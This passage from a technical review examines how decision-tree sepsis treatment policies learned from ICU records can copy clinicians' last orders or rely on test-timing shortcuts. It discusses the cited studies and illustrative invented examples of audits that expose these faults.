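Neither repair removes confounding by severity, which can make treatment look harmful when a policy is learned from outcomes. A cloned tree doesn't learn from outcomes, but it will reproduce the doctors' habits.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found this bias in policies learned from 21,189 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. Like the AI Clinician, their method sorts patients into clusters and recommends one treatment for each cluster. If a cluster mixes patients in septic shock with healthier ones, the healthier patients receive less treatment and survive more often, so the method recommends less treatment for everyone in the cluster. A leaf in a tree has the same weakness, because every patient who reaches it gets the same recommendation.

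Such estimates can be far off. In one of their results, the estimated value of a policy that never gives vasopressors and always gives the smallest amount of fluid didn't differ significantly from that of the doctors' own decisions. Confounding is a more plausible explanation than that withholding nearly all treatment does no harm. The bias wasn't uniform, however. Compared with doctors, the learned policy recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often, but for patients in septic shock it recommended the largest fluid volumes more often.

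To reduce the bias, Liu and colleagues included the previous 12 hours of treatment in the state. They also weighted the variables before clustering so that the clusters would follow the treatment given, survival and the stage of sepsis. With these changes, shock patients and other patients in the same cluster had received more similar vasopressor doses, though some mixing remained. The comparison covers only the clusters, so it doesn't show how much the advice improved.

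The weighting could also strengthen the tendency to repeat the last order. It favours variables associated with the current treatment, and in the trees of Matsson and colleagues the strongest of these was the last dose. A patient must have received vasopressors to meet the definition of septic shock, so clusters that separate shock from other sepsis partly separate treated patients from untreated ones. This may well reduce the confounding, but it makes the policy depend more on past treatment.

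The study that cut its windows at each treatment also tested leaving out treatment history, and found a bias in the opposite direction. Its neural networks learned from data on 7,956 sepsis patients. Without the cumulative doses of fluid and vasopressor in the state, the average recommended vasopressor dose was 1.6 to 1.8 times as high, and the fluid dose 1.7 to 3.1 times as high. The main network without this history recommended a vasopressor at every time point, which the team calls obviously harmful.

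Their explanation is that the harms of treatment build up. A patient who has already received a lot of fluid may be less likely to receive more, and may also do worse because of the earlier fluid. If the state doesn't include the earlier fluid, the poor outcome seems to come from giving too little now. In the earlier invented table of 200 patients, leaving out the dose made the drug look harmful, because the sickest patients were already on it and stayed on it. The direction of the bias depends on whether heavy past treatment makes further treatment more or less likely. The sepsis trees suggest that patients on vasopressors usually stay on them over a few hours, so the team's explanation may fit total fluid better than it fits vasopressors.

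Chance may account for some of the difference, because the networks without treatment history were very sensitive to the random starting point and the team kept the best of five runs for each design. Including the history did not remove the confounding. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, networks with the history were five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend a vasopressor. For the sickest patients, they rarely recommended the highest doses, which doctors commonly gave.

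Both studies give good reasons to adjust for past treatment, which a designer can do without letting the finished tree split on it.

### When the split is legitimate

If the tree only describes practice, a split on the last dose is legitimate even when it just repeats the last order. Doctors do repeat orders, and a tree that left this out would describe them badly. The split is also legitimate when a designer uses the tree to estimate how likely each treatment was, but the tree then needs more than the last dose. In the example, the copying rule gives a patient who starts the drug a 2.5% chance of starting it, and so a weight of 40. If the tree also uses her low blood pressure, the chance rises to 12% and the weight falls to about 8. In their arthritis data, Matsson and colleagues found that such weights, multiplied across visits, grew much faster when the model used only a coarse summary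 of the history.

A tree that gives advice has to meet a higher standard. The dose it splits on must come from before the decision, and among patients on the same dose, the patient's condition must be able to change the recommendation. To check the second requirement, a reader can follow the "already on it" branch to its leaves. If every leaf recommends continuing, the tree is repeating the last order, however many clinical splits the branch contains. The four-leaf tree in the example fails this check. A tree that recommends a lower dose once pressure has stayed above 75 and lactate is normal would pass, although someone would still need evidence that patients do well under that rule.

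A tree that learns from outcomes also needs records of enough patients whose doctors made the less common choice. Only 20 of the 200 patients on the drug came off it, and their doctors may have stopped it because the patients were recovering or because they were dying.

The designer can also make copying easier to see by changing what the tree predicts. If the labels are "start", "stop" and "no change" instead of "vasopressor" and "no vasopressor", the copying rule becomes a tree with a single leaf that always predicts "no change". This tree is still 96% accurate, but it clearly gives no guidance on when to start or stop the drug.

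## Whether a split on measurement patterns reflects illness or hospital routine

A tree that predicts when to start or stop a drug needs some sign that the patient's condition has changed, and a new blood test is one of the easiest to find in the records. But staff order tests for different reasons. A doctor may order a lactate test at three in the morning because a patient looks worse, while a nurse may draw one at six because the ward takes blood from everybody then. Both tests appear as "yes" in the column "lactate measured?", so a tree can't separate them unless they differ in another column.

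No published experiment appears to have tested how well a policy tree's split on measurement patterns works at another hospital. The evidence comes mostly from models that predict outcomes, along with one learned heparin policy that isn't a single readable tree.

### Counts, intervals and flags

Smith, Holder and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using conformal trees*, built models to predict sepsis from hourly intensive-care records at two Atlanta hospitals. For 36 variables, including laboratory tests and blood pressures, they computed how many measurements staff had taken so far and how many hours had passed since the latest one. These counts and times make up 72 of the model's 210 features. The table uses their example of eight hourly temperature readings and adds a missing-value flag, which is 1 if nobody took a reading that hour.

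| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°F) | – | 98.0 | 98.1 | – | – | 98.2 | – | 97.4 |
| Measurements so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Hours since the latest | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Missing-value flag | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A patient's test count can only rise during a stay. If a ward tests lactate every six hours, a stable patient has about 12 results after three days, while a dying patient who arrived an hour ago may have one. A split such as "more than eight lactate tests?" therefore largely separates patients by how long they have stayed. Dividing the count by the hours since admission removes most of this effect.

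The interval is −1 when a patient has had no measurement, which can mislead someone reading a tree. Because −1 is less than 0, the question "less than one hour since the last lactate test?" groups patients who have never had a test with those who have just had one, while a reader would assume that everyone on the "yes" side had a recent result. The tree can separate the two groups with another cut-off below zero, but a short tree may not have enough splits to do so. A large code such as 999 would instead group untested patients with those last tested long ago, which probably makes more clinical sense.

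Smith and colleagues define the count as the number of measurements before the current time, but in their example it includes the current hour's reading. This matters little when each row covers one hour, but in a four-hour treatment row it could cause leakage, because the count could include a lactate test that staff took after starting the drug.

### When staff test and what they find

The largest comparison of test timing with test results comes from Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*. They used the records of 669,452 patients who visited two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. They examined how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether a patient was alive three years later. Their models also included age, sex and race.

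Whether a patient had received a test at all was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, or 86%. Having the test was associated with a higher risk of death for 211 of these and a lower risk for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups. A "measured?" column can therefore indicate poor health or good health, depending on why doctors order the test.

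Agniel and colleagues then compared how well test results and timing predicted survival among patients who had received the same test twice. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the gap between the two tests. They could fit these models for 210 tests, and for 174 of them the results, the timing or both improved the prediction. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the 174 (68%). The most useful single variable was the gap between tests for 76 of the 210 tests and the value of the result for 56. The BMJ's October 2018 correction to *Biases in electronic health record data* changed only the range of one graph's axis.

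The timing of a white-cell count can predict survival better than its result. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour suggests illness even when the result is normal. Early-morning tests also came more often from patients staying in hospital, which explained part of the difference but not all of it.

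The hour of a test is probably much less informative in intensive care, where everyone is already in hospital and staff often take blood before the morning round. The findings also vary by test. Timing was more informative than the result for creatinine, bilirubin, platelets and white cells. The result was more informative for lactate, troponin and arterial oxygen pressure, although combining it with timing was better still. So a designer has less reason to split on the timing of a lactate test than on the timing of a creatinine test. But this comparison covers only patients who had the test, so it doesn't show whether "lactate measured?" would be a better split than the lactate value in a tree that also includes untested patients.

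Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple and looked at one type of test at a time, so the 68% figure doesn't show that timing would predict survival better than a full set of laboratory results. Survival after three years is also a very different target from the next vasopressor dose. Agniel and colleagues also warn that a model based on measurement patterns might work only at the two hospitals they studied.

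*Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) provides more direct evidence that sicker patients are tested more. It covered 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, each given a standard rating of general health. Patients in class 4, who had a severe disease that constantly threatened their lives, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. Nearly everyone in intensive care is seriously ill, so differences in testing there are probably smaller, and hospital routine may explain more of them.

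### Missing tests as a sign of stability

*Missingness as Stability* (Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2019) tested measurement-pattern features in a system that learns how to treat patients. The study used the records of 8,983 intensive-care patients at Stanford who received heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much heparin can cause dangerous bleeding, so doctors adjust the dose to keep aPTT, a measure of clotting time, between 40 and 80 seconds.

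The team first carried earlier readings forward and estimated any values that were still missing. They then learned one policy from these data alone and another from the same data with a missing-value flag for each incomplete variable. Both policies used many randomised trees to estimate the value of each dose. The reward subtracted points for each observation, to discourage long stays, and for readings outside the target range.

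The table gives four estimates of how each policy would perform on patients it was not trained on. Scores closer to zero are better. Weighting patients by how well their treatment matches the policy requires a model of how doctors choose doses, and the team tried this model with and without the flags.

| Where the team used the flags | Ordinary | Weighted | Stepwise | Stepwise weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
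| Nowhere | −0.547 | −2.159 | −1.137 | −3.843 |
| Evaluation only | −0.538 | −2.155 | −1.118 | −3.838 |
| Learning and evaluation | −0.504 | −2.049 | −1.046 | −3.710 |

The flags improved the score under all four methods, but Fleming and colleagues report that the gains were not statistically significant. All four methods use the same patients and policies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

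All three ordinary estimates are close to −0.5, but no policy should be able to score above −1 if every observation subtracts at least one point, as the paper describes. This can happen because the ordinary method divides by the number of patients, even if most of them have almost no weight. When few patients' treatment matches the policy, the estimate moves towards zero, which here appears as a better score. The weighted method avoids this by dividing by the total weight. Its score improved by 0.11 when the team used the flags throughout, less than half its standard deviation across the five test groups.

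In a separate analysis, Fleming and colleagues noted which of 13 other tests were missing each time doctors checked a patient's clotting time (aPTT), and measured how much aPTT changed between the previous check and the next one. For six of the 13 tests, aPTT changed significantly less when the test was missing. The median change was 32.7 seconds without a bilirubin test and 36.2 seconds with one. Liver problems can make aPTT unstable, so the researchers suggest that a doctor who orders bilirubin may be worried about the patient, and that a missing bilirubin test may mean the patient is stable.

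This is plausible, but the six tests provide fewer than six independent pieces of evidence. Laboratories calculate the INR from the prothrombin time, and these two tests have identical results in the analysis. Three of the others are liver tests that doctors often order together.

Hospital routine could also produce the pattern. Suppose a ward checks aPTT once a day in stable patients, as part of the full morning blood panel, but checks it alone every six hours after a dose change. The checks before and after a morning panel are up to two days apart, while those around a six-hourly check may be only 12 hours apart. aPTT has less time to change in the shorter period, so it would seem steadier when bilirubin is missing, even though these are the patients whose dose staff have just changed. The analysis can't rule this out because it compares neighbouring checks, not checks a fixed time apart.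 A tree that kept the heparin dose unchanged whenever bilirubin was missing could therefore be classing recently adjusted patients as stable when they are not.

### The same split in a second hospital

An invented example shows what can happen when a tree moves to another hospital. Hospital A has records of 1,000 four-hour windows. Staff drew lactate in 300 of them, and doctors then gave a vasopressor in 150. They also gave one in 50 of the other 700. Splitting on "lactate measured?" reduces the Gini impurity by

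0.32 − 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.70 × 0.133 ≈ 0.08

Suppose this is the tree's only split, and the designer recommends a vasopressor in any leaf where doctors gave one at least half the time. The "yes" leaf barely meets that threshold. Hospital B has equally sick patients, and its doctors also give a vasopressor in 200 of 1,000 windows, but its staff draw lactate in every window.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
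|---|---|---|
| Windows with a lactate test | 300 | 1,000 |
| Windows where the tree recommends a vasopressor | 300 | 1,000 |
| Windows where doctors give one | 200 | 200 |
| Windows where the tree and doctors agree | 800 | 200 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.50 |

At hospital B, the tree recommends a vasopressor in every window, including the 800 in which doctors would not give one. Its AUROC falls to chance because every window reaches the same leaf.

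The opposite fault is harder to notice. A third hospital might measure lactate at the bedside and store the results in a system the tree can't access. The lactate column would be empty, so the tree would never recommend a vasopressor. It would still match the doctors' decisions in 800 of 1,000 windows, the same as at hospital A, but it would miss all 200 patients they treated.

A hospital can also cause the problem by changing its own routine. If hospital A adds a routine lactate test in half of the 700 windows that had none, the tree will recommend a vasopressor in all 350 of those windows. At the old rate, doctors would have given one in about 25.

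Hospitals change how they measure and record. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which financial incentives for depression screening greatly increased new diagnoses. They also note that more than a dozen countries have campaigns to reduce unnecessary medical tests.

*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) describes a change of this kind at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. The newborn unit used paper records until October 2013, late in the two-year study period, so the researchers excluded babies under 12 weeks old. If those babies had been included, a missing value could have reflected the date rather than anything about the baby.

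Gao and colleagues' model predicted bloodstream infections caused by central lines, the catheters that deliver drugs into large veins. Missing-value flags gave the best average AUROC of the individual methods, at up to 0.782, compared with 0.776 for filling gaps with the median or most common value. But the team trained and tested the model on random portions of the same hospital's records from the same two years, so the test measured how useful the flags are only while routines stay the same. The researchers warn that changes in missing data over time could make the model less useful elsewhere, and a gain of 0.006 is a small benefit for taking that risk.

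There is much less measured evidence from treatment policies. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) take the AI Clinician from intensive care to the emergency department and ask whether the data there are adequate for such a model. The move would be especially hard for a tree that uses measurement patterns, because a patient who has just arrived has a test count of zero and an interval of −1, however sick she is. But the AI Clinician's 48 variables include no measurement-pattern features, so moving it can't show how a split on those features would perform.

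Smith and colleagues trained a separate sepsis model for each hospital. The models reached AUROCs of 0.738 and 0.667, but these figures don't measure how well a model trained at one hospital performs at another.

Withholding a recommendation when the data look unfamiliar might help. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* describes a sepsis predictor that marks unfamiliar cases as indeterminate, including those with unfamiliar patterns of missing data. This may not be enough at hospital B, where any single row with a lactate test can look like one of the 300 from hospital A. The change is obvious only across many patients, because the share of windows with a test rises from 30% at hospital A to 100% at hospital B.

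### Advice that changes what staff order

Using the tree can also change the routine. Suppose doctors at hospital A start using it and follow its advice in half of the windows where they would have decided otherwise. They now give a vasopressor in 75 more of the 300 windows with a lactate test, which raises the share treated from 50% to 75%. They give one in 25 fewer of the 700 windows without a test, which lowers the share treated from 7% to 4%.

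If the designer retrains the tree on these new records, the split on testing reduces impurity by about 0.21 instead of 0.08, so it looks almost three times as useful even though the patients are the same. The tree's agreement with doctors also rises from 80% to 90%, which a hospital could easily mistake for proof that the advice is good.

Treatment can also lead to more tests. If a ward requires a lactate test every four hours while a patient is on norepinephrine, "lactate measured?" stays at "yes" for as long as she is on the drug. A tree that recommends norepinephrine when the answer is "yes" will then keep recommending it because she is already receiving it. The split repeats the last order, just as a split on the previous dose would, but the reader sees only the name of a laboratory test.

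Agniel and colleagues point out that more frequent testing can be an early sign that a patient is responding poorly to treatment. A tree that links frequent tests to higher doses might therefore recommend more of a treatment that isn't working.

The tree may also change which tests doctors order. If a lactate test always brings up a vasopressor recommendation, doctors may avoid testing borderline patients. The tree then sends those patients to the "no vasopressor" leaf, and their doctors lack a result that could have shown the patients were getting worse.

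No study appears to have measured these effects for a treatment tree. The depression example shows that incentives can change what clinicians record, but it doesn't show how they would respond to advice about drug doses. Researchers could measure the effects by comparing how often staff order each test before and after a hospital introduces a tree, using wards without the tree as a control.

### A warning system that uses nurses' records

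The strongest evidence that measurement patterns can reflect illness comes from CONCERN, a system that warns staff when a hospital patient may be deteriorating. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, its model uses the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments to produce an hourly risk score. A worried nurse checks a patient more often, and the system shows this worry to the rest of the team.

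*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains that nurses record their concerns throughout the electronic record, but other staff rarely look at these notes. Yet a nurse's concern can be a good reason to act before the patient's vital signs change.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports a trial that randomised whole hospital units to use the system or provide usual care. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 74 units in two healthcare systems and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

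AMIA, an American association for medical informatics, reports a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death. The reduction calculated from the raw percentages is larger, about 42%, and the 35.6% probably comes from an analysis that adjusted for differences between the groups. AMIA also reports that the average stay was more than half a day shorter and the risk of sepsis 7.5% lower. The project plan on Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists mortality and length of stay as the primary outcomes, so the team didn't choose them after seeing the results.

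The trial is good evidence that measurement patterns are more than noise from hospital routine. The record captures some of what nurses notice through how often they check a patient, and passing that information on seems to have saved lives. The trial also shows that feedback doesn't have to ruin such a system, since the benefit appeared while staff were seeing the scores and could respond to them.

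But a warning and a dose need different information. If D is the pattern of nurses' checks, a warning needs the risk of a bad outcome,

P(bad outcome | D)

while the choice of treatment depends on how much the outcome would change with treatment,

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D]

where Y(1) and Y(0) are again the outcomes with and without treatment. A pattern can predict risk very well and still give no clue about which treatment would help.

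In an invented example, nurses are checking 100 patients unusually often. Without extra fluid, 20% of them will die, so the frequent checks are a justified warning. Sixty are short of fluid, and giving them more would lower their risk of death to 10%. The other 40 already have too much, and giving them more would raise their risk to 35%.

If nobody gets extra fluid, 20 of the 100 patients die. If a tree sends all 100 to a "give fluid" leaf, 20 still die: 6 of the 60 who need fluid and 14 of the 40 who don't. If the warning instead brings a doctor who examines each patient and gives fluid only to the 60 who need it, 14 die. The pattern of checks is the same in all three cases, and the benefit comes from what the doctor finds at the bedside.

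CONCERN works in this last way. Staff use its score to decide which patients to look at, then choose the treatment themselves. The trial compared units with and without the system, so it measured the combined benefit of the warning and the staff's whole response. It didn't test whether frequent checks can identify the patients who would benefit from a particular drug or dose.

A designer who wants to keep a measurement-pattern split could therefore change the leaf from "give a vasopressor" to "examine this patient now". At hospital B, the tree would then cause 800 unnecessary examinations instead of 800 unnecessary vasopressor recommendations. Staff would probably soon ignore the tree, but a doctor would at least see each patient before anyone gave the drug.

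## Which tests find shortcuts that reading misses

Before changing a leaf or deleting a split, a designer needs to know how the split affects the tree's advice, and the printed tree can be misleading about this. For example, the earlier four-leaf tree splits on the previous vasopressor dose and then on blood pressure, but it always recommends repeating the last order.

The designer can test which inputs the tree relies on by shuffling one input at a time among the 1,000 decisions. Shuffling the pressure readings changes no recommendations, but shuffling the previous doses changes about 320 of them and lowers agreement with the doctors from 96% to about 68%.

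### Removing or shuffling a column

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this kind of test to a sepsis policy. The policy is a neural network, not a tree, and it treats simulated patients in a benchmark. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built the benchmark from the records of about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III. It has 716 numbered states and the AI Clinician's 25 treatments, and a table gives the chance of moving from each state to every other under each treatment. 78% of the simulated patients survive under random treatment, and about 88% survive under the best possible policy.

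Gross first trained the network to copy an optimal policy computed from this table. He then let it practise in the simulation, where a safety layer replaced any treatment that wasn't optimal. The finished network saved 87.51% of patients, exactly the highest rate that any policy can reach. Two tests then measured how much it depended on each of its 47 input columns:

- Pruning sets all the network's connections from one column to zero, which has the same effect as entering zero in that column for every patient. COOL-MC, the software, then recalculates the exact survival rate.
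- Permutation shuffles one column's values between states, leaves the other columns alone, and measures how the chosen treatments change. It can rank the columns separately for each state.

Pruning the fluid dose from the previous four hours reduced survival more than pruning any other column. In the permutation test, the same column ranked first in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose without responding to the patient's condition, and he worries that such a policy would fail outside the benchmark.

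Inside the benchmark, however, the reliance may not matter. A simulated patient's course depends only on the state's number and the treatment. The network doesn't receive the number, but it receives the average values of the real patients grouped in that state. These are the same every time the state comes up, so the columns work as labels. If no two states have the same average age, a policy could in principle identify every state by age alone and still reach 87.51%. The optimal policy that the network copied didn't use any of the 47 columns. The benchmark therefore doesn't reward using lactate rather than the last fluid dose, and it can't penalise the wrong choice. The reliance would become a problem with a real patient, because her last dose is a much weaker guide to the rest of her condition.

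The tests also don't show that the policy repeats doses, because a policy that stopped fluids after every large dose would depend just as heavily on the last dose. Comparing the recommended dose with the previous one in each state would show whether the policy repeats doses.

Pruning a column from a trained policy doesn't show whether a new policy trained without it would do as well. The pruned network did badly because it had never been trained without the fluid dose. The other 46 columns probably still identify the states, so a new network without the dose might save just as many patients. With a tree, shuffling a column shows whether the existing tree uses it, and regrowing the tree without that column shows which other columns can replace it.

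The replacement values matter too. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) tested models of how sepsis progresses by replacing the treatment inputs with zeros, averages or shuffled values. A zero dose means the patient received no drug, which is common and differs from an unknown dose. Shuffling keeps the individual values realistic but can create impossible patients, such as one who received a litre of fluid in the last window but none since admission. Shuffling only among patients with similar totals reduces this problem.

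### Changing one measurement and leaving the rest alone

In a 2026 audit of two sepsis policies, Ren and Liao changed the patients' physiological values and checked whether the recommended treatment moved in the right direction. Sepsis guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation, so a higher lactate shouldn't lead to less treatment if nothing else changes.

Both policies are neural networks trained on MIMIC-III. The first, MedDT, imitates clinicians and can use the treatments given in the previous 24 hours. The second, HCT-RL, can't use past treatments and also learns from outcomes. MedDT did better on the usual measures. Its imitation error was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4.

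The lactate test has four steps:

1. Take each test patient's record and set lactate to the same level in every window.
2. Leave all the other variables as they were, and record the recommended fluid dose f and vasopressor dose v.
3. Combine them into a treatment intensity, √(f² + v²), and average it over all the patients.
4. Repeat this for 15 lactate levels, and calculate the rank correlation between lactate and intensity. It is +1 if treatment always rises with lactate and −1 if it always falls.

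HCT-RL scored +1.00, with treatment rising by about 10% across the lactate range. MedDT scored −0.67. Its treatment fell to about 15% below the starting level at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered. The abstract describes this as a fall in vasopressors, but the score combines vasopressors and fluids, so a drop in fluids alone could produce the same result.

Ren and Liao tested vasopressors separately by lowering patients' blood pressure, first by itself and then together with a rising heart rate and lactate. The second version of the patients is sicker, so a sound policy should increase the dose faster. HCT-RL did, but MedDT responded almost identically in both cases. On the newer MIMIC-IV database, MedDT recommended lower vasopressor doses for the sicker version. This is better evidence of a fault in vasopressor dosing than the lactate score.

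Ren and Liao attribute the lactate result to patients whose doctors had moved to comfort care. These patients can have very high lactate while their doctors withdraw treatment, and the records had no label for them. The explanation is plausible but untested. The AI Clinician's pipeline, which Ren and Liao followed, removes some of these patients, so either many remained or something else contributed. The two networks also differ in several ways besides their access to past treatments. Retraining MedDT without past treatments, with nothing else changed, would isolate the effect of that access. The lactate result comes from only one of five training runs, and Ren and Liao didn't report it for MIMIC-IV.

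Ren and Liao acknowledge that the method can create unrealistic patients. For example, raising lactate while keeping blood acidity normal can produce a patient who may never have existed. The lowest lactate level in the test was two standard deviations below the average. Because lactate values are skewed, that level could be below zero, yet it is the baseline for all the percentage changes.

A policy tree allows a more precise version of this test. Its advice changes only at its cut-offs, so the designer needs to test only one value in each interval between them. In the earlier invented hospital, which filled missing lactate with 1.8, testing 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 is enough to reveal the dip in vasopressor use at 1.8. Ren and Liao's levels were half a standard deviation apart, so a test with that spacing could easily have missed the dip.

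The designer can change the answer to "lactate measured?" from no to yes, keep every other input the same, and see whether the tree now recommends a vasopressor.

This test works best when clinicians know which way treatment should move as a variable changes. They know this for lactate and blood pressure, but not for every variable. Passing the test doesn't prove that a policy's advice helps patients. Ren and Liao describe their audit as a safety screen and say that a policy that passes still needs a clinical study.

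### Scoring the decisions that changed treatment

A tree can respond to lactate and blood pressure in the right direction and still fail to identify when to start a drug. Its ordinary accuracy can be high despite this failure, as it was for the earlier copying rule.

Suppose a second tree gives the same advice for patients already on a vasopressor but recommends starting the drug in 42 of the other 800 decisions. Doctors started it in 12 of those 42.

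| | Copying rule | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over all 1,000 decisions | 96.0% | 94.2% |
| Starts recommended | 0 | 42 |
| Starts correctly predicted | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Stops correctly predicted | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The second tree scores lower overall, but it is the only one that gives any guidance on starting treatment. To see this, the designer labels each treatment as a start, a stop, a change of dose or no change from the previous window. The designer then counts how many changes of each type the tree predicted, and how many it recommended when none occurred. Both counts are necessary because a tree that recommended starting the drug for everyone would find all 20 starts.

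No team appears to have published these scores for a sepsis policy tree. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* reports a related result, in which a behavior-cloning model predicted vasopressor doses much better than fluid doses. The researchers suggest that this may be because vasopressor doses are more often zero, or because fluid doses depend more on the individual clinician. Scoring only the changes in dose would help to separate these explanations, because an advantage that comes from long runs of zeros should shrink when the designer leaves them out.

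The score is easier to calculate when a separate tree predicts whether treatment will change. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* points out that this setup also lets a designer directly adjust the probability of switching treatments.

The main weakness is the small number of changes. With 12 correct predictions out of 20 starts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. A measurement shortcut can also do very well on this test if nurses often draw lactate just after a doctor starts norepinephrine.

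### Using only data from before treatment

The remedy is to evaluate a model using only information available before clinicians acted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues did this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) for the Epic sepsis model, which many American hospitals use. The model warns of sepsis but doesn't recommend treatment. It updates its score every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics.

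The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 3,766 with sepsis. For each stay, the researchers took the highest score before a cut-off time. They first set the cut-off at discharge, then at the time the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and then at the first sign that clinicians suspected it. That sign was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

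| Predictions included | AUROC | Flagged stays that had sepsis | Sepsis stays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and any such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Lactate was the first of them in 47.1% of stays. A prediction can therefore come before the patient meets the criteria but after a doctor has acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

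Some of the Epic model's fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from predicting earlier, which is harder for any model because there is less information. Kamran and colleagues compared it with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. The simple model's AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's fall was 0.06 larger, and reliance on orders may explain only that difference.

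The scoring method may also help explain why 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without it went home after a median of 86 hours. If the researchers took the highest score over a longer period for patients without sepsis, those patients had more chances to reach a high one. Comparing patients over equal periods would avoid this problem.

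*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports an Epic spokesperson's response that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings and published on its benefits to patients. The model could help patients even if it doesn't recognise sepsis before doctors do, because a warning may still speed up care that has already begun.

Moving the cut-off for one type of order at a time helps show which orders matter. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.61 before fluid orders but 0.53 before blood cultures. Doctors often order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so that order may reveal more of their thinking.

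For a vasopressor tree, the designer can keep only the windows up to each patient's first dose. The copying rule then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because nobody is on the drug yet and all patients reach the same leaf. Ending each record just before the first lactate order likewise gives all patients the same answer to "lactate measured?". The test doesn't work for advice about reducing or stopping a drug, which needs records from after treatment began. It also treats the first order as the first sign of suspicion, although a worried doctor may have been watching the patient for hours.

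### Keeping shortcuts out of the tree

The designer can prevent some of these faults by recording, for every value, when the event happened and when staff could see it. A value belongs in the state only if staff could see it before the decision.

An automatic check finds later information even in columns with harmless names. For a sample of decisions, the designer deletes all data that became available after the decision, reruns the whole pipeline and compares the new state with the old one. If total fluid, SOFA or a filled-in laboratory value changes, the original column contained later information. The check doesn't work if the database stores only the time of the blood draw, so the designer then has to add a realistic delay for laboratory results.

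Another precaution is a list of allowed variables. The simple model in the Michigan study used one, and it scored only 0.02 below the Epic model before patients met the sepsis criteria. But the list should depend on how the pipeline calculates each column, because a policy without past doses can still recover some of them from SOFA. Nursing scores may also reflect clinical judgement. Copying the last dose is an easy way to reduce imitation error, so HCT-RL's much larger error doesn't measure any harm to patients from leaving past treatments out.

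Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, train trees to avoid questions whose answers are often missing. They define a model's *missingness reliance*, ρ, as the share of cases in which it needs at least one missing value to reach an answer. Training then minimises

prediction error + α × ρ

where a larger α makes missing values more costly. The tree algorithm applies a similar penalty whenever it chooses a split.

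Suppose a split on lactate reduces impurity by 0.08, but 60% of the rows at that node have no lactate result. A split on blood pressure reduces impurity by 0.05 and has no missing values. If α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which lowers lactate's score to 0.02, so the tree splits on blood pressure. Lactate can still appear further down, because if staff tested 95% of the patients with low blood pressure, the penalty in that branch is 0.005.

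Stempfle and colleagues tried the method on six datasets, none from intensive care. These are the results for single trees on four of them.

| Prediction | AUROC, ordinary tree | AUROC, avoiding tree | Reliance, ordinary tree | Reliance, avoiding tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of diagnosis in suspected dementia | 72.7 | 74.1 | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| Credit risk | 73.8 | 73.8 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| High or low life expectancy | 92.2 | 89.7 | 18.3% | 12.3% |
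| High blood pressure | 82.3 | 82.4 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The largest loss in performance was 2.5 points, for life expectancy, and even there the confidence intervals overlap. But the selection rule limited the loss in advance, because the researchers chose the model with the lowest reliance from those that reached at least 95% of the best AUROC in validation. The ordinary trees also already had fairly low reliance, so the loss could be larger in intensive care, where most laboratory values are missing in any given window.

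The method is still worth trying on a cloned treatment tree. As Stempfle and colleagues argue, doctors make decisions from the observations they have, so a tree that follows the order of their tests should seldom need a result they didn't have.

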